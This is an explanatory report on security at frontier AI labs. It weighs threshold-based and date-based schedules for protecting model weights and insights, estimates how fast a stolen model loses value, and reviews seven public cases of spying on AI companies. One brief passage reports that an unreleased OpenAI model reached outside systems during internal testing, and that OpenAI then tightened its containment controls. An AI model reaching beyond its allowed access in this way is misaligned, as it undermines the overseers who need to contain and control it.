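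So far, outside checking has been informative but not binding. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR could make this criticism only because Anthropic had stated a claim and shown its evidence. But Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer still make the final judgement. According to the analysis of version 3.1, Google DeepMind's framework also relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

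Another argument for thresholds depends on who bears the loss. Before a lab's models become dangerous, much of what a spy could take consists of trade secrets. If a rival learns a cheaper way to train models, the lab loses revenue and part of its lead, so it has reason to protect those secrets even without a safety policy. A pandemic caused with the help of a stolen model would mostly hurt people outside the company, so public promises and laws are needed to guard against that risk.

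This division of labour is reasonable, but it assumes that the lab's loss is about as large as the harm from the theft. A foreign developer that sells mainly at home might take few customers from an American lab, even if the stolen method helped its country's army. The lab would then have too little reason to protect the secret. If outside reviewers are right that the leading labs can at best stop criminals, commercial interest alone has not produced strong security either.

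### What strict security costs

*Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that strict security restricts access to models and slows research, and that safety research may suffer most. Researchers may even have to live on site under RAND's highest level of protection for insights.

Anthropic has started to measure how much productivity it would lose under extreme security practices. In October 2026 it reported that it had built a prototype of its main workflows and infrastructure under such practices, with most of the effort going into running workloads in prototype environments to measure the loss. A few months earlier the company had written that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, though it now plans to put some systems that run models into isolated environments soon.

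In another example, OpenAI tightened network access and permissions across its research systems after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal testing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts). OpenAI was trying to contain its own model, but many of the same controls would help keep out thieves. The pause suggests that these controls can slow the company's most valuable work.

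There are two reasons to think strict security would hurt safety research more than other research. First, people who study how a model works internally need its weights, and many of them work outside the labs, so they would lose access before anyone else. Second, safety depends on many people being able to see evidence of problems. Anthropic used to share its complete risk reports with all regular-clearance staff. Since July 2026, it has guaranteed them only to at least 200 employees and given the rest a lightly redacted version, partly because some of the information is so sensitive. Mowshowitz describes a similar conflict in defending against distillation, where users might want to see more of a model's reasoning to know what it is doing, but showing it would give rivals useful training data.

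But some security measures help safety research. Anthropic wants to keep complete records of its important AI development work and search them for signs of theft, dishonest employees and misbehaving models. It has also begun signing all the text its models produce internally so that it can detect tampering, and has already caught one harmless glitch this way. Security conflicts with safety research mainly when it limits who can access a model.

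A lab bears these burdens every year the measures are in force. In the first section's example, an interest schedule means running the isolated facility for three extra years, from 2027 to 2030. If isolation slows safety research, the lab may have a well-guarded model in 2030 but understand it less well. This is the best argument for waiting, and it is strongest for measures like isolation that disrupt everyone's work. It hardly applies to thorough patching or better control of passwords.

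### Whether the warning comes in time

A threshold schedule works only if the lab notices in time that a model has crossed the threshold. This is hard because a model may fail a test for an ability it has if the testers do not draw that ability out. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or giving it several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models to be low.

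Testing for dangerous capabilities has become harder as models have improved. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". By August, according to ai.rud.is, models scored too high on Anthropic's best task-based tests for the results to distinguish between them.

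In one test of whether AI could replace Anthropic's researchers, models try to find the causes of problems that the company's staff had already solved. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could fully substitute for its researchers. According to Mowshowitz, Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and a model used only inside the company scored 62.8%. Two more gains of that size would bring the score above 85%. The score is useful as a warning, but the gap could close within a few model releases.

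The labs have several answers to late detection. One is to act when they can no longer rule a capability out, without waiting for proof. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, saying it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons. OpenAI says that in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it set out additional security controls and further testing. Google DeepMind (2025) runs early-warning evaluations and says it applies some protections before a model reaches a threshold. In April 2026 it added a new kind of marker, called Tracked Capability Levels, in certain domains.

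These improve on a simple tripwire, but they depend on the lab's willingness to be strict with itself. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, a lab would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. Anthropic's record gives this some support. It widened its exclusion of insiders in the same month that it first activated ASL-3, and it revised its automated-research threshold twice between April and July 2026. It gave reasons each time, and the research threshold has been hard to define. Still, a lab weakens its advance commitment when it revises its rules just as they begin to constrain it.

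Lead time is the more serious difficulty. If a protection takes L years to put in place and the lab starts when its model reaches the threshold, the protection will be L years late. Early-warning tests avoid this delay only if the warning comes at least L years before the threshold.

Anthropic's original policy called for a "6× buffer", meaning that tests should give warning while the threshold was still a sixfold increase in effective computing power away (a measure that counts both added computation and better methods). The current policy uses a ninefold increase per year as an illustration, and at that rate the buffer would last just under ten months. That is long enough to change how staff get access to weights, but far too short to build an isolated facility. Anthropic removed the fixed buffer in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to specify the right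 size.

Setting the threshold well below the real danger would leave more time before the danger arrives. Anthropic now describes its automated-research threshold this way. A lab reaches it if AI doubles the overall pace of AI progress, which the August report calls a potential early warning. The report's main concern is a much faster acceleration, equivalent to effective computing power growing between a thousandfold and ten billionfold within a year. But if AI systems started to speed up their own development like that, the time between the warning and the danger might be short.

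The remaining answer is to plan by date. METR (2025) published a template framework, based mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, that includes a heading for estimated timelines to higher risk tiers. A lab that fills in that part honestly could count back from its estimate to decide when each security project must begin.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* partly does this. By April 2026, well before any model had reached the relevant threshold, the company had begun two exploratory security projects and looked at which systems would take longest to change. It has also set goals for ordinary hardening, with deadlines that apply even if its models stop improving. Anthropic calls such goals ambitious but achievable and says it will publicly grade its progress on them, but it does not treat them as hard commitments.

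The dates are tight, however. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. The roadmap's main security goal is to achieve, by July 2027, "a strong majority" of a list of improvements against attempts to compromise the company's models. In May 2026 the company postponed one stage of the exploratory work by four and a half months so staff could concentrate on those improvements. In October it reported that it had largely finished the prototype but had not focused on the physical security an isolated facility would need.

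## The case that early protection against states buys little

Sceptics of early security make two independent claims. One is that no company can keep out a determined top-tier state, so the effort would be wasted. The other is that a state gains little by stealing a model before models become dangerous, so there isn't much to protect.

### Whether a lab can keep out a top-tier state

A blunt version of the first claim appears in the comments on *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do?*, a post on the forum LessWrong about AI making AI research ten times faster. One commenter wrote that labs would need RAND's SL5 security by then, first for their weights and soon after for their algorithmic secrets. Another, who had worked in formal security, replied that fully state-proof security is "not a thing".

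The first commenter then proposed a more precise standard. A Chinese operation ranked among the country's top three cyberattacks of the year should have an 80–90% chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. If the risk is constant, that allows a 5–11% chance of theft per year. The critic thought nobody could protect a file in use that well, for two reasons. RAND's measures don't address many standard spying techniques, so even a lab that adopted them all would have gaps. And no company would adopt them all, because complete isolation and a tightly controlled supply chain are too disruptive. In the critic's experience, people who were told what their desired level of assurance required would refuse, then adopt a much weaker substitute and treat it as equivalent.

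The second reason is a prediction about what companies will be willing to do, which a law or government money might change. But the critic saw no way around the problem, because security strict enough to work would practically shut a lab down and let a competitor without it take the lab's position. The critic would rather prepare for the harm that follows a theft, but doubted that labs would do even this, because that would mean admitting that their defences will probably fail.

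Opinions among the experts RAND interviewed ranged from SL3 being enough to nothing being enough, and the experts also disagreed about particular measures. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a lab cuts the number of people with access to perhaps the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or infeasible. Public evidence does little to resolve these disagreements, because many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

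Both ends of this range are arguments against spending on SL4 and SL5, but only one supports the claim that early protection against states achieves little. The other, that SL3 is enough to stop a state, implies that a lab can protect itself fairly cheaply and should do so soon.

RAND agrees with the critic more about the present than about the future. In 2024, it judged that off-the-shelf products could not feasibly defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. But it tried to limit SL5 to measures that engineers could develop without novel research, and it thought the result could plausibly stop most top-priority operations. So the first claim is credible today for the few operations that a leading state most wants to succeed. It applies much less to that state's other operations, or to anyone else's.

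### How fast a stolen model loses value

The second claim rests largely on how quickly models become outdated. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing power, so the amount a thief saves by stealing a given model shrinks every month.

Suppose a model cost $100 million to train, a little more than the $78 million that RAND reports for GPT-4. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a rate at which the computation needed to match a model halves about every eight months. If chip prices stay the same, matching this model after t months would cost $100 million × 2^(−t/8), which is $50 million after 8 months, about $35 million after 12 and $12.5 million after 24.

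Some newer estimates are much faster. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post by a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of a tenfold fall per year once all of a model's training is counted. The 80% range is 2 to 50 times, and the author admits that the guess could change from day to day.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* comes closer to measuring what it takes to match a model without stealing it. It tracks how quickly the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls after some model first reaches it, including savings from distillation. For models from 2023 to 2025, the analysis found a 16- to 60-fold fall per year, depending on how it averaged the results, and its author expected about a 20-fold fall the following year.

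| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Cost after 8 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Epoch AI's range) | $63 million | $50 million | $25 million |
| 2.8× (halving every eight months) | $50 million | $35 million | $12.5 million |
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | $22 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| 20× (the catch-up analysis's expectation) | $14 million | $5 million | $250,000 |
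| 50× (high end of Epoch AI's range) | $7 million | $2 million | $40,000 |

These estimates are uncertain. In the catch-up analysis, the yearly fall ranged from about 2 times to about 30,000 times depending on the level of ability, and developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which measured progress by the length of task a model can complete, estimated only 3.5 times per year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) still found that published estimates differed by an order of magnitude. But even at the slowest rate in the table, a thief who waits two years could save three-quarters of the original cost.

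The sum also omits what a developer spends on failed experiments, staff and hardware, because it counts only the computation for training. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of its V3 model, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. A stolen file could spare a thief some of those costs as well.

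A bigger problem is that the cost falls because methods and data improve, and a rival benefits only if it finds these improvements itself, reads about them, copies them from a model's outputs or steals them. If the labs kept their methods secret and prevented distillation, their old models would keep their value for longer. A sceptic who wants to leave weights unprotected because they age quickly is therefore assuming that the know-how will keep spreading.

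The ageing of stolen models also matters less if the thief can come back. The calculation covers a single theft, but an intelligence service that stays inside a lab's network for years can take each new model as it appears. Each new model is worth more than the last, because the computation that labs use to train their largest models has been growing about fivefold per year.

A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so two years later, but by then many more groups may be able to build one like it. If the cost of matching a model falls tenfold each year, one that cost $100 million could be matched for $1 million after two years. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that limits based on computing power would probably stop working if this decline continued, for instance if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Protecting a dangerous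 model's weights therefore provides a limited time to prepare, perhaps only a year or two.

### Chips, rivals and cheaper routes

A thief also has to pay to run the model, and Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this could become the larger expense. Labs had begun to get better results by letting a model compute for longer on each question. If training stayed at about GPT-4's level while labs used a hundred times more computation per answer, stealing the weights would save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model. Running the model on the scale of a leading commercial service would cost the thief far more than that, and the same chips would handle only 1% as many tasks as before.

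The opposite can happen if labs use the extra computation during training. A lab can have a model reason at length about a problem, then train the next model to reach the same answer directly. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in roughly this way. The next model's weights then contain the results of the earlier computation, which makes them more valuable to steal. Ord expected labs to do both.

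A shortage of chips matters most to a government that wants thousands of automated researchers. In Tadepalli's mathematical model of AI research, once AI can do a large enough share of the tasks, total research effort equals the number of human researchers plus the number of researchers' worth of work that AI can do on the available chips. If a country has 1,000 AI researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of another 1,000, stealing an AI model that can do AI research would at most double its research effort, even if the AI model could do every task. Tadepalli wasn't studying theft, and the mathematical model leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments, which would probably make the limit tighter.

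States also have easier options than theft. Chinese open models were only about three to six months behind the frontier by the estimate in the second section, so a stolen model might stay ahead of a free download for just those few months. *China's AI Heist*, an article about distillation, notes that such models are now moving onto laptops and phones. A state that wants a capable assistant for its officials can download one legally, and distillation may get it closer to the frontier without a break-in.

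The sceptics have a good case about the weights of released models that aren't dangerous, though labs have other things worth stealing. Protecting those weights against a state's best operations would be expensive, and the state would lose little by waiting.

### Stolen insights and unreleased models

The value of a stolen algorithmic insight depends on how much computing power the thief has and how long the thief would have taken to find it independently. Suppose a state spends $1 billion a year on computing power for training, and a stolen method makes all of it 1.5 times as productive. The method is then worth about $500 million a year until the state's own researchers would have found it, or about $250 million in total if they would have found it in six months. The weights of our $100 million model would save the state at most about $100 million in training costs, however many chips it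 has.

An insight is worth more to a thief that can train large models. Some insights also give a larger efficiency gain at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient when trained with 10^15 arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times more computation. These were tiny models, and nobody has run the same experiment near the scale of frontier models. But if the pattern holds, a state with few chips would gain less from such an insight than the lab it stole from, while a state with many would gain nearly as much.

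The same research suggests that a few ideas matter far more than the rest. When the researchers extrapolated their results to 2023 levels of computing power, the switch to transformers accounted for 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale). Most of the remainder came from a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both ideas were public, so nobody had to steal them. A spy may gain little from a typical trade secret but would gain a great deal from the next idea of that size, which a lab may not recognise immediately.

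Some insights need hardly any chips to use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that methods for refining a finished model, or for getting more out of it when it runs, take little compute to apply, so a small team could use them to improve a publicly available model. The sceptics' point about open models counts against them here, because the better open models are, the more a stolen method of this kind can achieve. A thief that can't use an insight could sell it to someone who can.

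Data may deserve more attention than it gets. Epoch AI thinks much of the recent progress came from better data, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and practice environments for their models. A thief with many chips could use the stolen data and environments to train several generations of models. RAND's scheme for insights covers methods of preparing data but leaves out the raw datasets.

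The sceptical case is also weaker for Banerjee's main exception, an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. Nobody outside the lab can download or query such a model, and a short lead could matter far more than usual. If AI progress became ten times faster, six months would bring five years of progress at the old rate. But much depends on whether progress itself speeds up that much or only the research labour behind it. The commenter who called for SL5 conceded that complete protection against states might not be the top priority if AI only multiplied research labour and progress depended mostly on other things.

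The same commenter worried that a foreign government might secretly use a lab's own model and cluster for weapons research. It would then need neither a copy of the weights nor its own chips, so the chip shortage would not be an obstacle. Limits on how fast data can leave the building would do little to stop it, because the model's answers contain little data.

### What imperfect security still achieves

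The sceptics' two claims are in tension, because if a stolen model loses most of its value within a year, a defence doesn't have to hold for ever. At Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold fall per year, a lab that delays a thief by twelve months reduces what the thief saves on training from $100 million to $10 million, even if the thief eventually gets in. The critic on LessWrong may be right that nobody can promise 80% protection for two years, but for most models a lab could get much of the benefit from less protection than that.

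Imperfect security also makes theft more expensive. In RAND's scheme, a state can get past SL3 with an operation costing up to $10 million, far less than the cost of training a $100 million model. To get past SL4, it would often need an operation from the top class, with a budget of up to $1 billion. Few models would be worth that for the saving in training costs alone. The real difference is probably smaller because, according to RAND, a state that already has the tools and staff can mount each further attack for much less than the total cost. But even the strongest states can run only a handful of top-priority operations, so targeting a lab means giving up an operation elsewhere.

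Reaching SL4 would also reduce the number of thieves. If only the best attackers in China and Russia still got through, a few governments would hold the model instead of dozens of governments and an unknown number of criminals. Those few have their own reasons to keep it from terrorists. There would also be fewer copies to steal from thieves, who may guard them worse than the lab did.

This benefit is largest for dangerous models, but some of the protection is worth having much earlier. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that the first two levels of protection for insights impose little burden and that labs could probably begin on the third today, whichever attackers they expect. States can also use the routes open to amateurs. Closing those routes doesn't make a lab secure against states, but it forces a state to take a harder route.

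A different objection is that better security could do harm. *Hot Take*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if anyone could steal a trained model, nobody would profit from training one, so companies and countries would have less reason to race. Making theft harder would then encourage the race. The author noted that investors don't behave as this argument predicts, since OpenAI had just raised $40 billion even though, in the author's view, states could almost certainly steal the leading labs' models already. One explanation is that a thief can't easily take a lab's customers because it lacks the chips to serve them. If so, poor security does little to slow the race and still lets rivals steal from the labs. The author also set aside the risk of misuse, and accepted that anyone mainly worried about it has a much stronger reason to want better security.

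## What is known of spying on AI companies so far

Both schedules depend on when capable states start trying to steal from AI labs, and those states may have started already. The public evidence consists of seven main cases, four of which came to light in autumn 2026.

Press reports tend to call all seven cases espionage, but the evidence of a link to a government is much stronger in some than in others. In the strongest cases, prosecutors or a government have formally named a state. In others, officials, investigators or the victim suspect a state, but nobody has brought a charge that says so. In the rest, nobody has publicly shown a link to any state.

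| When | Target | What the person or group wanted | Known losses | Tie to a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to December 2023 | Google | Designs for AI chips and data centres | Thousands of pages | None shown, since a judge overturned the espionage convictions |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | Unknown | Details of its technology from staff discussions | None shown |
| Spring 2024 | OpenAI staff and other AI experts | Probably unpublished information about generative AI | None reported | China suspected |
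| September 2026 | OpenAI | Conversations in a meeting room | None confirmed | Saudi Arabia suspected |
| Reported October 2026 | Nvidia's chief executive | Information about him, and influence over chip sales | Unclear | China suspected |
| Charged November 2026 | Staff of a defence software company, apparently Palantir | Personal details and data from their devices | Photographs of laptop screens | Russia named in charges |
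| Disclosed November 2026 | Anthropic | Jobs, under false identities | None disclosed | None shown |

### A state named in charges

American prosecutors now accuse somebody of working for a foreign government in only one case, and it has the least to do with frontier AI. In November 2026 they charged Igor D'iu, a Russian national, with acting as an agent of Russia, conspiring to do so, interstate stalking and identity document fraud. The indictment describes the target as a large technology and defence company whose software Ukraine uses in its war with Russia. Martin (2026) identifies the company as Palantir in *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow*. Palantir did not respond to a request for comment.

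D'iu's handlers allegedly gave him dossiers on employees, including one executive, listing their home addresses, relatives, careers and supposed weaknesses. He photographed laptop screens in cafés near the company's Palo Alto office and carried equipment that his handlers could use to collect data from nearby staff. He once followed a woman's car for nearly 30 miles, until she found a police patrol and asked for help. The court filings do not indicate whether the handlers obtained any data from employees' devices.

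The evidence tying D'iu to Russia is fairly detailed. The FBI says that the Russian government recruited, directed and paid him, and FBI agents found dossiers, forged documents and $18,035 in cash at his home. According to Martin, D'iu told investigators that his handlers said he was working for "the Motherland". No court has tested any of this yet, but it is much more evidence of state involvement than anyone has made public in the other six cases.

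D'iu also said his handlers told him they chose Palantir because it was helping Ukraine. Russia would have the same reason to watch a company that made artillery shells. Palantir's software organises data and runs other companies' AI models, and a thief who got into its systems would not find the weights of a frontier model that Palantir had trained. The case is therefore weak evidence that Russia wants what the frontier labs have.

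This case is better evidence of what Russia is able and willing to do. The dossiers and the surveillance took place in the region where many of the labs' researchers live, and the same methods would work on them. If a lab's models became as useful to Ukraine as Palantir's software, Russia would have the same motive to target that lab.

### A state suspected

The earliest known attempt on a frontier lab that investigators have linked to a state came in the spring of 2024. That May, the security company Proofpoint reported that hackers had sent malicious emails to Americans who worked on AI in universities, industry and government. Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets in the hackers' latest campaign, all of whom seemed to be connected to one leading AI organisation. It thought the hackers probably wanted unpublished information about generative AI.

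OpenAI said in October 2024 that the same group had targeted its staff through their work and personal email addresses. It called the group "a suspected China-based adversary" and said the attempt had failed because its filters kept the emails out of the company's inboxes. The group had also used ChatGPT to help with its research and programming until OpenAI closed the accounts.

A group can be based in China without working for the Chinese government, and Proofpoint said it could not confidently tie the emails to a particular state objective. Some circumstantial evidence supports a state link. Researchers at Cisco had earlier found the same kind of malware in an attack on Uzbekistan's foreign ministry, which would interest a government more than an ordinary criminal. The hackers had also chosen a handful of specialists, which takes some research. The case suggests that somebody in China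 wanted the labs' knowledge by the middle of 2024. But malicious email takes fewer resources than most spying methods, so the case is weak evidence of how high a priority this was.

The next known attempt to spy on OpenAI was allegedly made by an employee. On 30 September 2026 the company found an audio recorder hidden in a conference room at its San Francisco offices. It traced the device to Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, told the FBI and fired him. According to prosecutors, cited in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room about half a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use it. They say OpenAI then put a camera inside, which filmed him coming in and checking where the recorder had been. They also say that before his arrest he had left a bag containing his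 wallet and a second recorder in another room.

The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October. He is charged with intercepting oral communications with a device, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government. But they have alleged in court that he was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that prosecutors also say a Saudi military official bought the business-class tickets on which Alfozan's wife and infant son left for Saudi Arabia in October.

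*Espionage Comes For AI* (Bhutia, 2026) adds that a Riyadh investment firm with a Saudi prince among its partners listed Alfozan as a venture partner. Public records and press reports also linked him to a group of Saudi technology professionals in Silicon Valley who advised organisations in Saudi Arabia. Bhutia notes that none of this proves Alfozan was acting for a government. The Saudi royal family is large and involved in much of the country's business, so an engineer who also worked in Saudi investment might well know one of its members. The tickets are harder to explain this way, though the official could have been a friend or relative.

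In the October filing that Al-Monitor quotes, prosecutors wrote that Alfozan's conduct was criminal whether he meant to enrich himself, help a foreign government, or both. They called the matter a national security concern and said more serious charges might follow.

Judge Alex Tse at first refused to release Alfozan because he thought there was a significant risk that the engineer would not appear in court. On 24 November he allowed release on a $1 million bond. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, quotes the defence's motion. In it, the defence said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence had assumed, "without support", that their investigation was over.

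Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. He has to wear an ankle monitor and stay at home in northern California until his trial. The trial is due to start in January 2027, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026). He is to pay half of the bond, and three longtime friends are to guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

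The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* says the judge cited insufficient evidence that Alfozan was spying for the Saudi government. 凤凰网 gives a narrower reason, that he was not an imminent flight risk. Either way, the judge ruled on bail, not on whom Alfozan was working for, if anyone. The phrase "no new evidence" comes from the defence's summary of what prosecutors conceded, and it does not rule out any evidence prosecutors already had. Still, more than six weeks after the arrest, the government had not brought the charges it had hinted at.

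A precedent makes the suspicion reasonable. Bhutia recalls that in 2019 American prosecutors accused two former Twitter employees of spying on users for Saudi Arabia. A jury convicted one of them, an American citizen named Ahmad Abouammo, in 2022. Prosecutors could show the jury evidence of payments and an expensive watch, but nobody has produced similar evidence about Alfozan.

OpenAI said it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That statement does not cover conversations, which are what a recorder in a meeting room would capture. An overheard conversation can reveal a valuable idea, as RAND's experts feared, and Bhutia describes this room as one that OpenAI used for highly sensitive discussions. The company said the recorder had been there for only a few days, but it has not said publicly whether the device captured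 anything useful.

If Alfozan acted alone, he is the kind of insider that SL3 is meant to stop, and OpenAI caught the recorder quickly. If he was working for Saudi Arabia, the case would show that a state doesn't have to be a leading cyber power to reach a frontier lab. Most discussion of SL4 and SL5 focuses on China and Russia, but many more governments could recruit an employee than could break into a well-defended network.

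Nvidia makes the chips that most AI labs depend on, though it is not a lab itself. In October 2026 the New York Times reported that American authorities believed Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, was a Chinese spy. In November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged in a letter to employees that he had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, whom he didn't name. (The two Huangs are not related.) *What we know about the mystery woman* (Scribner 2026) relays the newspaper's account that China's Ministry of State Security recruited Alice Huang to find out about him and to influence his views on selling AI chips to Chinese firms.

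It is unclear what she learned from him or passed on to Beijing, and Nvidia's board says it has no reason to believe she obtained trade secrets. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the story "groundless speculation" and an attempt to smear the country, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rejects Claims of Spying on Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). China would probably deny the story even if it were true, so the denial is weak evidence. But the public case against Alice Huang consists of what American officials reportedly believe. Nobody has charged her with spying, and outsiders can't examine the officials' evidence.

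Even if the allegation is true, the target was access to chips. Megaspeed rents out computing power, and Scribner cites a report that it bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia's chips. American authorities were already investigating the company. A state that wants the labs' models should also want chips to run them. But an effort to get chips may not mean that China wants those models, since it could use the chips to train and run its own without stealing anything from a lab.

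### No state shown

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. It was the company's first known break-in. The hacker did not reach the systems in which OpenAI builds and stores its models. The company's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and they told the staff and the board but not the public or the FBI.

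The OpenAI break-in provides almost no evidence about state espionage, because the only public view of who did it is OpenAI's own, and the company never asked the FBI to check. It does show that an intruder, possibly an individual rather than a state, could reach a conversation among researchers. Such a conversation may hold the kind of algorithmic insight that Aschenbrenner wanted to protect first. He worked at OpenAI then, and after the break-in he wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to keep its secrets from China and other foreign adversaries.

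The best-documented theft happened at Google. Linwei Ding, an engineer who had joined the company in 2019, copied confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of them work together, and the network hardware that connects them. The government counted 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Knowing how to build the machines that train AI models could help a developer for years, though the files did not include model weights.

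While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In his application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, he wrote that he planned to help China's computing infrastructure reach "the international level".

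In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the defendant intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes the verdict as the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts and left the seven theft convictions in place.

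The judge's main difficulty was the order of events. Ding had finished copying the files in April 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from September 2023 onwards. Prosecutors argued that he had planned it all along, which Chhabria had called a "real stretch" at a hearing, Courthouse News reports. In his ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. In his view, the evidence suggested only that Ding had developed an intent "to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023.

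On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release. The maximum was ten years on each count. Ding must also repay nearly $190,000 and pay a fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports the fine as $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) reports it as $25,000.

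The case of Ding, a former Google engineer, used to be the strongest public example of state espionage against an AI company, and older accounts still present it that way. A court has since overturned his espionage convictions but left his theft convictions in place, so the case is now one of theft by an employee who hoped to get rich. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* distinguishes a commercial recipient in China from the Chinese government.

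But the distinction matters more to a court than to Google. China had announced that it wanted AI computing power and was offering support to people who could provide it, and Ding used this in his pitch to investors. A government that offers such support can attract stolen technology without asking anyone to steal. So the case shouldn't count as evidence that Chinese intelligence was after Google in 2022, but it does show that Chinese demand already gave an insider a reason to steal.

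Before it listed on the stock market in November 2026, Anthropic told American regulators in its filings that it had been, and expected to continue being, "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure people after they join, Constantin reports.

The warning about pressure on staff describes a possibility, while the sentence about false identities describes something that had already happened. That sentence is probably true, because a company that misleads investors about such things can face lawsuits, but it doesn't say who the applicants were or how many there were. American prosecutors have brought several cases over North Koreans who took remote technology jobs under other people's names, largely to earn wages for their government. If Anthropic's applicants belonged to such a scheme, a state was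 involved, but it may have been more interested in their wages than in obtaining a model. Others may have been ordinary fraudsters.

### Stolen weights and hidden cases

None of the seven cases is a confirmed theft of model weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case as of December 2025, and the cases reported since then do not change this. Weights have leaked in other ways. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights on an internet forum. But Meta had already handed out copies, so the leak is little evidence of whether a spy could obtain a model that a lab keeps to itself.

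The less likely a theft is to become public, the less reassuring it is that none has been confirmed. If one theft in ten became public, there would still be about a 53% chance that none of six separate thefts had (0.9^6 ≈ 0.53). The true rate could be lower, since national security experts told RAND that few state attacks become public. A company could probably recognise a stolen copy of its model if it found one on sale, but if an intelligence service ran the copy on its own computers, the company would have nothing to find.

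Some people close to the labs think undetected spying is already common. Bhutia reports that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said on a podcast in October 2026 that he was 90 percent certain China had spies inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Coxon may know things that outsiders don't, but his estimate is only an opinion without his reasons for it.

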